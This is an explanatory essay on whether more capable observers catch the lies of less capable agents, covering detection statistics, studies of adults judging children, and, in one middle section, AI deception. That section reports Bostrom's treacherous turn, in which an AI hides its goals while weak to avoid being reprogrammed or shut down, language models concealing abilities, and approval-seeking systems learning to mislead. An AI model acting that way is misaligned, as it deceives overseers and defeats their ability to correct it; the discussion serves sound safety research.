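# Do more capable observers detect the lies of less capable agents?

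## What does it mean to detect a lie, and how is success measured?

Lie detection means working out whether someone believes what they are saying, based on their words and how they say them. Psychologists have run experiments on lie detection since at least the 1940s, mostly by showing students short recordings of strangers. More recently, AI researchers have studied how to detect lies told by language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a model that lies to its testers could pass as safe when it isn't.

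Many people assume that lies become transparent when the observer is much more capable than the liar. By this reasoning, a clever overseer should see through a simple machine as a parent sees through a child. Jennifer Gongola, who worked on a review of experiments with adults judging children, remarked in Live Science's *Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie* that people suppose either that children are poor liars or that adults are good detectors. One of these suppositions could be right while the other is wrong.

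Some vocabulary helps to turn the assumption into something an experiment could refute. The sender is the person or model whose statement is in question. The observer is the person or model who judges it (psychology papers usually say "judge" or "receiver"). The capability gap is the difference in general ability between them, in either direction. The assumption then makes two predictions:

- Keep the sender the same, and a more capable observer will catch more lies at the same rate of false alarms.
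- Keep the observer the same, and that observer will catch a less capable sender more often, again at the same rate of false alarms.

The condition about false alarms is essential because anyone can catch every lie by calling everybody a liar. Experiments also need to change only one side at a time. A wide gap can come from a strong observer or a weak sender, and varying both together makes it impossible to tell which made the difference.

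### What counts as a lie

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which is that to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, even if the statement turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade is there. The prisoner lied under the traditional definition, although what he said was true. Someone who makes an honest mistake says something false without lying.

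True statements can also mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She answers, correctly, that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. She is trying to deceive her boyfriend, but on the traditional definition she isn't lying to him (some philosophers would count it as a lie). An observer who finds that a statement is false has not yet detected a lie, because the sender may not have known it was false.

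AI studies tend to use a looser definition. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, and they note that ordinary usage normally also requires an intention to deceive. Belief is hard to establish in a model, so researchers often use a proxy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests detectors on a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. Its correct answers elsewhere are the proxy for belief, and the instruction is the only test of intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want detectors for the narrower category of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order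 to bring about some outcome. They doubt that researchers yet have examples they can label with confidence.

### What "capable" can mean

A detective who exposes a false alibi may be unusually clever, may be trained in interviewing suspects, or may have the security footage. People would call the detective capable in all three cases, but these explanations are largely unrelated, and a dull observer with the footage will do better than a brilliant one without it.

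The everyday assumption is about general ability, so a fair test has to keep training and access to facts equal. The largest review of the psychology experiments, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), does roughly this. It left out studies in which observers had been trained or could use aids such as polygraph records, and it recorded separately whether observers had jobs that might make them experts.

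The distinction is easier to overlook in AI research. One of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested is a strong language model that reads the sender's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. If such an observer does well, its success may come partly from its intelligence and partly from having read that reasoning. A comparison with a weaker observer would need to give both observers the same chain of thought.

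### The standard experiment

In the usual psychology experiment, researchers record people making statements, some true and some false, and play the recordings to observers who have never met the speakers. The researchers know which statements are lies, but the observers don't and have to mark each one as truth or lie. In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo collected, 41 observers judged 16 statements by 16 different speakers, and a statement lasted 52 seconds. For 343 of their 384 groups of observers, exactly half of the statements were lies.

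In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) had 51 adults take turns as sender and observer. The participants first filled in a questionnaire on ten matters of opinion, such as a ban on smoking in public places, so the researchers knew who was lying later. They then sat in circles of five or six. In each round, one person turned over a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, and argued for their real opinion or a false one for about 20 seconds while the others judged. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

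An old objection to such studies is that people who lie because they were instructed to on a card are not really deceiving anyone. Wright and colleagues answer that the listeners in their game had not agreed to the lie and stood to lose by believing it. The objection is stronger for language models that researchers have told to lie, because there is more doubt about whether a model knows its own opinion about smoking than about whether a person does.

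A more important limit of the design, for the question of capability, is that observers usually can't question the sender or look anything up. This helps isolate ability, because all observers have almost no access to the facts. But it also means a poor score shows only how well people judge a stranger from words, voice and face.

The choice of senders also affects measured accuracy. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people made over 19,000 judgments of one another's answers to short questions. Average accuracy was 55% whichever way they counted it, but it varied much less between observers (a standard deviation of 3 percentage points) than between senders (8 points). Some people are easy to read, and others look dishonest when they are telling the truth. A high or low score in an experiment with only a few senders may therefore depend more on those senders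 than on the observers, and a comparison between two groups of observers means little unless both groups judge the same people.

### Scoring the observer

A statement is either a lie or honest, and the observer either flags it or clears it, so each verdict has four possible outcomes. Two rates are enough to describe the results. The true positive rate is the share of lies that the observer flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements cleared, and guessing gives 50%.

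Bond and DePaulo found that people, on average, flag about 47% of lies as lies and judge about 61% of truths to be true. The false positive rate is therefore 39%, and balanced accuracy is 54%. The gap between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) also lists truth bias, accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies as the standard measures for language models that act as observers.

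None of these rates includes the base rate, the share of all judged statements that are lies. In the laboratory, it is nearly always half. Suppose instead that one statement in ten is a lie and that the same observer judges 1,000 statements.

| | 500 lies, 500 truths | 100 lies, 900 truths |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 235 | 47 |
| Honest statements flagged | 195 | 351 |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 12% |
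| Overall accuracy | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% | 54% |

When lies are rare, the observer raises 398 flags and 351 of them land on honest statements, so a flag is now very weak evidence of a lie. Overall accuracy still rises from 54.0% to 59.6%, because the observer is better at recognizing truths than lies and more of the statements are now true. Calling all 1,000 statements true would give 90% accuracy without catching any lies. Real experiments can have the same problem. In two of the experiments in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, only a quarter of the statements were lies on average, so a participant could have scored 75% by answering "honest" every time.

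The arithmetic assumes that observers keep the same two rates when lies become rarer, but a person who meets few lies might become more trusting. The communication researcher Timothy Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park made the same assumption when they predicted that overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. If people are truth-biased, accuracy should then rise in a straight line as honest statements become more common. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people and found this straight-line rise each time. So the worked example is probably a reasonable approximation of what people do, and an overall accuracy figure from one base rate shouldn't be applied to another.

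Suspicion also complicates measurement, because two observers can be equally good at telling lies from truths while one is much more willing to accuse. Bond and DePaulo found that groups of observers who caught more lies also tended to recognize fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53), and concluded that studies differ mostly in how suspicious the observers are.

Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for decisions under uncertainty, gives a way to separate the two. It treats each statement as producing some amount of suspicion in the observer. Lies produce slightly more on average, but both kinds of statement vary along a bell curve and the curves overlap. The observer says "lie" whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The sensitivity index, d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on where the threshold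 sits. Wright and colleagues give the formula, in which *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

*d′* = *z*(true positive rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

For the observer in the example, d-prime is *z*(0.47) − *z*(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so d-prime is about 0.2 in both columns of the table. A value of zero would mean the observer can't tell lies from truths at all.

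Judging from their rates of correct and incorrect judgments, observers who caught 47%, 57% and 86% of lies were about equally good at telling lies from truths. The players in Wright and colleagues' game caught 57%, ten points more than the usual figure, but they also judged 49% of honest statements to be lies. Those two rates give a d-prime of about 0.2, so the higher catch rate doesn't show that competition made them better at detecting lies. MSUToday (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI judge caught 85.8% of lies but recognized only 19.5% of truths, which also gives a d-prime of about 0.2.

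AI researchers more often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It applies to detectors that give each statement a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the bell-curve picture holds, a d-prime of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. Like d-prime, AUROC ignores both the base rate and the threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when its threshold is badly placed. Cooney and colleagues report one case with an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means the scores helped distinguish lies from honest statements but the yes-or-no verdicts were barely better than guessing.

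Anyone who uses a detector has to pick a threshold, and it needs to be strict when lies are rare. Cooney and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the detector flags 1% of a model's ordinary replies. At a false positive rate of 1%, an observer who still caught 47 of the 100 lies in the example would raise only 9 false alarms, and 84% of the flags would be correct. An average person, with a d-prime of 0.2, who became strict enough to flag only 1% of honest statements would catch fewer than 2% of the lies, again assuming bell curves.

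## Why might a more capable observer see through a lie, and what limits this?

One reason a capable observer might see through a lie is that lies are hard to keep consistent. True statements about the same events can't contradict one another, so an honest sender needs only a decent memory to tell a consistent story. Someone who falsely claims to have spent Tuesday at a conference in Lyon may need to invent a train, a hotel and a speaker, and make each detail fit with the others and with whatever the observer already knows. Ten invented details make 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 20 make 190.

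A more capable observer should be better at noticing when a lie contradicts the facts or the liar's earlier statements. They are more likely to know that no trains ran on Tuesday, and to remember at the end of a long conversation what the liar said at the start. They can also put themselves in the liar's position and work out what a person with something to hide would say. A less capable liar, meanwhile, is more likely to forget a detail or fail to prepare for an awkward question. Together, these effects would expose most lies when the gap in capability is wide.

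*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) studies artificial players that try to conceal their roles. In one example, a red player can see "the general". If blue knows this, a certain move gives red away, but if blue doesn't know, red may be able to make the same move safely. To deceive blue, red therefore needs a belief about what blue believes about red, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind.

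*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a framework for agents that may be deceiving one another, uses the term "depth of mentalising" for how many layers of reasoning about each other's reasoning an agent can manage. In such models, an agent with less depth is formally incapable of accurately inferring the intentions of an agent with more. This doesn't mean that a deeper observer will always see through a shallower liar. Extra depth may also stop being useful quite early. The hidden-role paper stops at second-order theory of mind because earlier research had found little benefit in going further. If people are similar, an observer who is vastly more capable than the liar may be no better at detecting the lie than one who is slightly more capable.

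A more capable observer may see through a weaker agent's lies mainly because the weaker agent is bad at lying. According to *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), an AI system must be able to perceive its situation, make a plan and carry it out in order to deceive. A system that is bad at any of these will probably deceive badly or not at all.

### Is it harder to fake good values than to have them?

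In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel bases an argument about AI safety on the idea that less capable agents are poor liars. He argues that if people teach an AI human values through interaction and experience while its intelligence is rising towards human level, it will probably adopt those values genuinely.

Goertzel's essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) argues that, under certain conditions, an AI taught human values will probably learn to have them rather than fake them. The teaching has to be reasonably consistent and thorough, and it has to cover the AI's own dealings with people in real situations. The AI must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. Goertzel thinks learning to have human values is then much simpler than learning to fake them, and a system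 with few resources to spare will probably end up with the simpler solution. He says the same applies to human children.

Goertzel argues that human values are a tangled network of beliefs and judgments, so anyone pretending to hold them has a lot to get right. He adds that webs of lies quickly become complicated, and that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it, although they could in principle just go along with it. He also drew on Richard Loosemore, another critic of the view that advanced AI is likely to be hostile. Loosemore argues that an AI that responded to "maximize human happiness" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it should have failed far simpler requests long before.

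Goertzel was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn". In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals. Bostrom imagines researchers testing the AI in a closed environment and growing more confident with each good result. They have also watched driverless cars have fewer accidents as they got smarter over the years, so they infer that smarter AI is safer. The trend is real, but it reverses once the AI can succeed without their approval.

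*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel about how an AI with bad values behaves at intermediate levels of intelligence. At low intelligence, the AI can do only simple tasks, so the difference between its values and ours hardly shows, while at high intelligence it may be too powerful to stop. Bostrom argues that, in between, the AI realizes people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew its values, and discovers that it can pretend. Goertzel argues that it will probably do something objectionable before it has learned both that people object and how to hide it. Baum and colleagues use the term "sordid stumble" for this second outcome, in which an AI reveals its bad values before it becomes able to deceive people about them.

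The sordid stumble applies the everyday assumption about lie detection to AI. It depends on a period when people are more capable than the AI and the AI's first attempts at deception are clumsy. The core of Goertzel's argument for it is sound. A sincere agent only needs to know how to behave well, while a pretender needs to know this and also keep track of its own aims and when it can safely act on them.

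But the extra burden could be small. Baum and colleagues quote one of Bostrom's examples of a possible AI goal, counting the grains of sand on an island. A goal like that adds very little to a system that already knows enough about human values to imitate them. The system also only needs to imitate them when people are watching, so Goertzel's argument is much stronger when the teachers test the AI in many different situations than when they repeat the same few tests. He grants that the argument may hold for some designs and fail for others. The human brain, for instance, seems to understand other people partly by reusing the processes behind its own thoughts and feelings, so sincerity takes little extra effort, but an AI might not work that way.

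In some versions of the treacherous turn, the AI never tells a clumsy first lie. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, it can only do this by being helpful. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too strong to stop by then, it never needs to lie. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing during the early period, because the AI wasn't hiding anything. Similarly, a system rewarded for answers that people approve of could gradually become good at winning approval, including by misleading people, without ever going through a stage of obvious lies.

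Baum and colleagues tentatively gave the sordid stumble a weight of 0.9 and the treacherous turn 0.1. One of their reasons was that the AI of 2017 could recognize faces but was nowhere near able to outwit people with a web of lies. That reason is much weaker now. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models fabricated statements or deliberately concealed their abilities. Researchers did catch those models, as Goertzel would expect, but we can infer little from this about how many lies went undetected. Baum and colleagues also point out that an unskilled deceiver can still succeed if nobody is trying hard to notice, which applies to all lie detection.

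### What ability doesn't provide

Many lies concern facts that only the liar knows. In Wright and colleagues' game, an observer could have read every study of smoking bans and still not know whether a speaker meant what they said. General knowledge helps when a lie involves public facts, as the one about the trip to Lyon does, but it helps with lies about feelings or memories only if the liar says something that can be compared with other evidence.

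Intelligent people can usually get better at a task by practising it, but only if they find out when they were wrong. Chess players find out when they lose, but people who believe a lie usually never discover their mistake, and people who wrongly doubt an honest person often don't either. A parent who catches five of a child's 20 lies knows about only those five, so it seems to the parent that the child always gets caught. This could partly explain why it seems obvious that more capable observers detect the lies of less capable agents, and it means that even long experience may do little to correct that assumption.

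The web of lies also depends on the liar saying enough for details to conflict. A child who has eaten a biscuit and is asked about it can say "no", which is exactly what an innocent child would say. That answer contains only one detail, so there is nothing for it to contradict, and copying it takes almost no skill. If the observer has only that word to go on, being more capable doesn't help.

### The most that any observer can achieve

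The point about the biscuit has an exact mathematical form. Suppose that half the senders are lying. Let *P*₁ be the distribution of what liars say, meaning the share of liars who make each possible statement, and let *P*₀ be the same for honest senders. However an observer reaches their verdicts, the result is a set *S* of statements that they flag as lies. They correctly flag a share *P*₁(*S*) of the liars and wrongly flag a share *P*₀(*S*) of the honest senders. The two groups are the same size, so

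accuracy = ½ *P*₁(*S*) + ½ [1 − *P*₀(*S*)] = ½ + ½ [*P*₁(*S*) − *P*₀(*S*)]

A better observer chooses a set that makes the last bracket larger. The largest value that the bracket can take, over all possible sets, is by definition the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV. Therefore

accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often liars and honest senders make each possible statement. It is 0 when both groups make every statement equally often, and 1 when they never make the same statement. An observer who decides at random whether to treat some statements as lies gets the average result of several fixed sets of statements to treat as lies, so they can't do better than the best single set.

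Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, proves the same result in terms of errors, showing that the false positive rate and the share of lies missed add up to at least 1 − TV. He also shows that the best test, which flags exactly those statements that liars make more often than honest senders do, reaches this limit. The expression for accuracy above is also the formula for balanced accuracy, so the ceiling on balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate.

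Canonne's survey also includes the data processing inequality, under which no processing of the data can increase TV. Slowing down a recording or running it through software may help an observer get closer to the ceiling, but even a brilliant analysis of a statement can't raise that ceiling.

An example makes this concrete, with numbers that are invented for the purpose. A researcher hides a toy, tells a child not to look, and leaves the room. Half of the children peek. When the researcher comes back and asks whether they peeked, every child says "no". The liars' answers and the honest children's answers are identical, so TV is 0 and the best possible accuracy is 50%. A professor of psychology and a five-year-old who read the answers would do equally well. (If they could also see the children's faces, the two distributions would have to include the faces, and TV might be above 0.)

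Now the researcher asks what the toy is. Suppose that 60% of the liars name it, forgetting that they aren't supposed to know, while 5% of the honest children name it by a lucky guess. This is semantic leakage, in which liars reveal knowledge an honest sender wouldn't have. The shares who name the toy differ by 55 percentage points, and so do the shares who don't, so TV is half of 1.10, or 0.55. The best possible accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.55/2, or 77.5%. With 100 liars and 100 honest children, an observer who flags everyone who names the toy is right about 60 of the liars and 95 of the honest children, which is 155 out of 200.

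An observer who doesn't realize why naming the toy matters could still score 50% on the same answers. So ability made no difference before the follow-up question, but after it, scores can range from 50% to 77.5% depending on the observer's ability.

The observer's access to evidence and the liar's skill limit how accurately lies can be detected, and the observer's ability determines how close they come to that limit. In the example, a hidden camera in the room would raise TV to 1. If instead the liars became more careful and only 20% of them named the toy, TV would fall to 0.15 and the ceiling to 57.5%, however intelligent the observer.

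Measured accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. In Bond and DePaulo's review, the average observer flagged lies only 8 percentage points more often than truths, so TV for the recordings they watched was probably at least about 0.08. It could be much higher if the recordings contained clues that people missed. We can't tell from a low score alone whether the observers were bad or there was little evidence to find.

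### Rare lies and repeated questions

The 50% in the example depends on half the children being liars. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the exact formula for other cases, which multiplies each distribution by its share of the population before comparing the two. Suppose that only 100 children in 1,000 peeked and lied. If all 1,000 children just say "no", the best possible accuracy is 90%, achieved by calling everyone honest. If they are then asked about the toy, flagging every child who names it catches 60 liars and wrongly flags 45 honest children. This raises accuracy to 91.5%, again the best possible. The question adds only 1.5 points here, compared with 27.5 when half the children were lying, although the same share of liars name the toy.

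Repeated observation can make up for weak evidence if the samples are independent and TV is above 0. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies this mathematics to telling AI-written text from human writing, where TV shrinks as models get better at writing like people. It cites a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples. That is about three samples at a TV of 0.55 and about 150 at 0.08. At a TV of 0, no number of samples is enough.

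This supports the idea that liars are easier to catch in long conversations than in short ones, but only under two conditions. First, the answers have to be independent, and a child who has decided to deny everything will answer the tenth question much like the first. Second, the observer has to know how liars and honest senders talk, and most people have never had reliable feedback on this. An observer who wrongly believes that liars avoid eye contact will become more confident with each answer, but no more accurate.

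The same limit applies to testing an AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one AI in five has bad values. Half of the bad ones fail the first test, and the other half always answer exactly as a good AI would. An AI that passes then has an 11% chance of being bad, down from 20%. If it passes another thousand tests of the same kind, the chance is still 11%, because the remaining bad AIs pass them all too. Goertzel and Bostrom can be read as disagreeing about how many bad AIs would remain. To catch them, testers would need a test on which they behave differently from good AIs, such as one where the AI believes nobody is watching.

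### What experiments should find

If these arguments are right, an observer's ability should matter little when observers only watch a recording, as in the standard experiment. In the reanalysis by Levine, Daiku and Masip, accuracy varied much less between observers than between senders, which fits this prediction. But we would also expect this result if the recordings were full of clues that almost nobody knows how to use. If a person or machine did far better than everyone else on the same recordings, that would be evidence of such clues.

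Ability should matter more when observers can question the sender, because they have to think of asking about the toy and then notice what the answer reveals. Chen and colleagues list cross-examination over several turns and consistency tests across tasks as methods for detecting deception by AI. Both force a liar to produce more statements that could contradict each other. But if the experimenter gives every observer the same good question, the more capable ones should lose much of their advantage.

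Observers who can check facts should do even better, and ability should help them mostly with knowing where to look. Someone who thinks to ask the hotel in Lyon for its guest list will catch a liar whom a less resourceful observer would miss, but either observer could read the list once they had it.

A less capable agent should be easier to catch when its lie takes work to maintain, but hardly any easier when the lie needs only one word.

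## Can adults tell when children are lying?

Children are a good test of the everyday assumption that more capable observers can detect the lies of less capable agents, because adults are much more capable than children and the gap narrows with age. If a wide gap makes lies easy to detect, adults should catch most of the youngest children's lies and do steadily worse as children get older.

Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas. The meta-analysis combined the results of 45 experiments, in which 7,893 adults judged whether 1,858 children aged 3 to 15 were lying. On average, the adults were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 63.8% of true statements and 47.5% of lies, and their accuracy on lies didn't differ significantly from guessing.

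The two rates give a d-prime of about 0.29, compared with 0.20 for adult senders in Bond and DePaulo's review. *Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016), the master's thesis behind the published article, reports slightly different rates, 59.7% for truths and 49.4% for lies. These are averages that count every experiment equally, and they give a d-prime of about 0.23. By either estimate, adults are at best slightly better at judging children than at judging each other.

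### What the children lied about

The thesis sorts most of the experiments into four kinds:

- **Temptation (12 experiments).** A researcher leaves a child alone with an exciting toy and tells the child not to look at it. Most children look, and most of those then deny it. Nobody tells them to lie.
- **Common events (19 experiments).** Children describe something like a museum visit or a dog bite. Some of them really experienced it. Researchers have asked the others to make it up, or have told them what to say.
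- **Games (5 experiments).** An adult plays with a child and may or may not touch the child, for example on the nose. An adult then coaches the child to tell the truth or lie about it.
- **Witnessed wrongdoing (6 experiments).** A parent or researcher breaks a toy or steals a book in front of the child, and may ask the child to cover it up or blame someone else.

In most of the experiments, adults watched videos of the children and judged whether each one was lying. Gongola left out studies in which the adults had aids such as a polygraph, and studies that showed children's faces without sound. Gongola also left out children who said false things because of a bad memory or a misleading question, since they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

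Average accuracy in the experiments ranged from 32% to 68%, with a median of 55%. This is much more variation than chance would produce if all the experiments were measuring the same thing, so children are probably easier to judge in some situations than in others. But accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four kinds of experiment, and even in the most successful experiment the adults got about a third of their judgments wrong.

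The thesis also compares false denials with false reports of things that never happened. If lies are easier to catch when they take more work to maintain, adults should catch more false reports than false denials, because the child has to invent a story instead of just saying "no". They caught 49.9% of false reports and 47.2% of false denials, which isn't a significant difference. This counts against the argument about webs of lies, at least for the short interviews in most of these experiments. A child who answers only two questions about an invented museum visit has little opportunity to contradict anything.

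### Are younger children easier to catch?

Comparing age groups is the most direct test of whether the size of the gap in ability matters, because the observers are always adults and only the children's ability changes. Sixteen experiments compared younger with older children, but they defined "younger" differently, so Gongola regrouped the children for the thesis.

| Age of children | Average accuracy of adults |
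|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 60.1% |
| 6 to 9 | 56.7% |
| 10 to 15 | 52.5% |

Adults tended to do better with younger children, as people commonly assume, but the overall difference between age groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). If age made no difference, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time. In the five experiments that included all three age groups, adults did significantly better with the youngest children than with the oldest. Gongola calls the age analysis exploratory because each comparison includes only a few experiments.

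The trend is probably real, since it fits what psychologists know about how children's lying develops. But it's small compared with the gap in ability between adults and children. Children aged 3 to 5 are about the least capable liars who can be interviewed, and adults still got two in five judgments wrong.

This may be partly because observers never see the worst liars lie. A child who peeks at the toy and then confesses has told no lie for an adult to judge. *Adults’ Detection of Deception in Children* (Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which researchers coached 20 children, aged from about two and a half to eight, to lie about playing with a toy. Only seven kept up the lie for a whole conversation. A parent who has often seen children fail to keep up a lie could reasonably conclude that young children can't lie, and still be bad at recognizing the lies that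 children do keep up.

### Catching more lies by being more suspicious

In one of the 45 experiments, the same observers watched both children and adults. The recordings were about five minutes long and showed ten children aged 5 to 7 and ten adults aged 18 to 24 answering the same 30 questions about a play session with a research assistant. The assistant had touched half of the 20 on the nose, neck and bare stomach. The other half falsely claimed that he had, as the researchers had asked them to.

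The 144 students who watched the recordings were right 50% of the time about both the children and the adults. They caught more of the children's lies than the adults' lies, but they also wrongly doubted more of the honest children. Their average d-prime was 0.001 for children and 0.006 for adults, so they couldn't tell lies from truths in either group. They were less inclined to believe children. If the researchers had counted only the lies caught, children's lies would have seemed easier to detect, as people commonly assume. The recordings showed only ten children and ten adults, so the experiment can't rule out a modest difference between children and adults in general.

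### Coaching helps older children and may hurt younger ones

Warren and colleagues studied how adults judge children whose parents have helped them prepare. They interviewed 96 children about an injury serious enough to need emergency treatment. Half had suffered such an injury, and the other half made one up and tried to fool the interviewer. Half of each group had practised their story with a parent for 10 to 20 minutes a day on the four days before the interview. Then 1,074 students each read the transcript of one interview and judged whether the child was telling the truth.

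Overall, the students were right 50.5% of the time. For each group of children, the table gives the share of liars and of honest children whom the students judged to be lying.

| Age | Uncoached liars flagged | Uncoached honest children flagged | Coached liars flagged | Coached honest children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 60% | 54% | 65% | 46% |
| 8 to 10 | 54% | 50% | 35% | 29% |
| 11 to 14 | 51% | 52% | 33% | 51% |

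Warren and colleagues report that the students detected the youngest children's lies at above-chance rates, whether or not the children had been coached. For the uncoached children, this seems to be mostly general suspicion, because the students also judged 54% of the honest ones to be lying. Among the coached five- to seven-year-olds, however, the students flagged liars 19 percentage points more often than honest children, which is the clearest case in the experiment of adults detecting the lies of less capable agents.

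Coaching may have backfired for these children because they had to remember their parents' suggestions, fit them into the story and answer new questions at the same time. Warren and colleagues say that the youngest liars gave contradictory or unbelievable information. Coached children also said more, averaging about 371 words to uncoached children's 263. This fits the idea that a longer lie gives a weak liar more chances to make mistakes.

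Children of 11 to 14 seem to have had no such difficulty. The students believed about two-thirds of the coached liars but only half of the coached honest children, so they were right about this group less than half the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the coached true stories may have sounded too perfect, or that parents put less effort into rehearsing a story their child already remembered. But each figure in the table comes from only eight children, so one or two convincing liars could have changed it a lot.

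In other experiments, coaching doesn't always backfire for young children. Warren and colleagues describe one in which children aged 4 to 7 discussed a real or invented event, such as a fishing trip, with their parents several times. Adults who watched the interviews believed 72.5% of the children, whether or not they were lying, and were right 51% of the time. In an earlier experiment with injury stories, adults judged 74% of coached lies to be true. The meta-analysis found no significant effect of coaching on accuracy, but it could have missed one if coaching helps older liars and hurts younger ones, because the two would offset each other in an average over all ages.

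Coaching can also defeat criteria-based content analysis, a more systematic method in which trained assessors score a statement for features that are common in true accounts. Warren and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers taught some children what the assessors would be looking for. The assessors could tell honest children from liars who hadn't been taught the criteria, but not from those who had. The researchers couldn't teach children of 5 and 6 to use the criteria successfully. So a child can fool a more capable observer if a capable adult has helped prepare the lie.

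### Do teachers, social workers and police do better?

Twelve of the experiments in the meta-analysis included people who might have relevant experience, such as teachers, social workers, police officers, customs officers and judges. According to the thesis, these professionals were right 56% of the time and laypeople 54%. The two-point difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It may not reflect better judgment, because most of the experiments with laypeople included no professionals, so the two groups were partly judging different children.

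More recent results don't suggest a larger advantage. *Detecting children's true and false denials of wrongdoing* (Domagalski, Gongola and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with 285 and 410 American adults, nearly a fifth of whom worked with children. Those who worked with children were no more accurate than the others in either study. Parents were right more often than non-parents in the first study (56% compared with 48%), but not in the second, larger one.

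More life experience doesn't seem to help adults detect children's lies. *Younger and older adults’ lie-detection and credibility judgments of children’s coached reports* (O’Connor, Lyon and Evans, 2019) found that older adults were worse than younger adults at telling children's lies from truths, and were also more trusting and more confident. *Use of global trait cues helps to explain older adults’ decrements* (O’Connor, Lyon and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of this difference to older adults relying more on general impressions of the child.

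Adults' confidence barely predicts whether they are right. Across 17 experiments in the meta-analysis, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.068, so confidence accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in accuracy. Warren and colleagues found no relationship, and their students were more confident about coached children than uncoached ones, although they caught fewer of the coached lies. Overconfidence also extends beyond judging children. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) reports that younger and older adults both overestimate how well they detect lies.

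### Parents judging their own children

Strangers may do badly because they don't know how a particular child normally behaves. Parents know this about their own child and have had years to learn how the child looks when lying. They are also who people usually mean when they say that adults see through children.

Evans, Bender and Lee (2016), in *Can parents detect 8- to 16-year-olds' lies?*, tested whether adults can tell when children are lying, using recordings of 108 children (PsyPost, 2016) who had been left alone with the answers to a test. Some had peeked and lied about it, while others truthfully said they hadn't peeked. Three groups of adults judged the recordings: the children's own parents, parents of other children, and students without children.

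According to Brock University's *Brock research shows parents struggle to detect their children’s lies*, parents were right about their own children 54% of the time, and two groups of strangers were right 51% of the time. Neither parents nor strangers did significantly better than guessing. But parents judged their own children very differently than the strangers did, believing 93% of the honest children and catching only 8% of the liars.

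The parents flagged 8% of lies and 7% of truths as lies, so they were hardly more likely to doubt a child who was lying than one who wasn't. Their balanced accuracy was 50.5%. Their overall score of 54% fits these rates if about 54% of the children were honest. In that case, a parent could have scored 54% by believing every child without watching the recording.

The thesis also covers an experiment by Talwar, Renaud and Conway (2015) with 250 mothers and their own children, who had been told not to peek at a toy. Nearly every mother whose child told the truth believed the child, by far the strongest result for truths in the meta-analysis. This alone doesn't show that the mothers could tell their children's lies from truths, since the parents in the experiment by Evans and colleagues recognized honesty nearly as well but missed 92% of lies.

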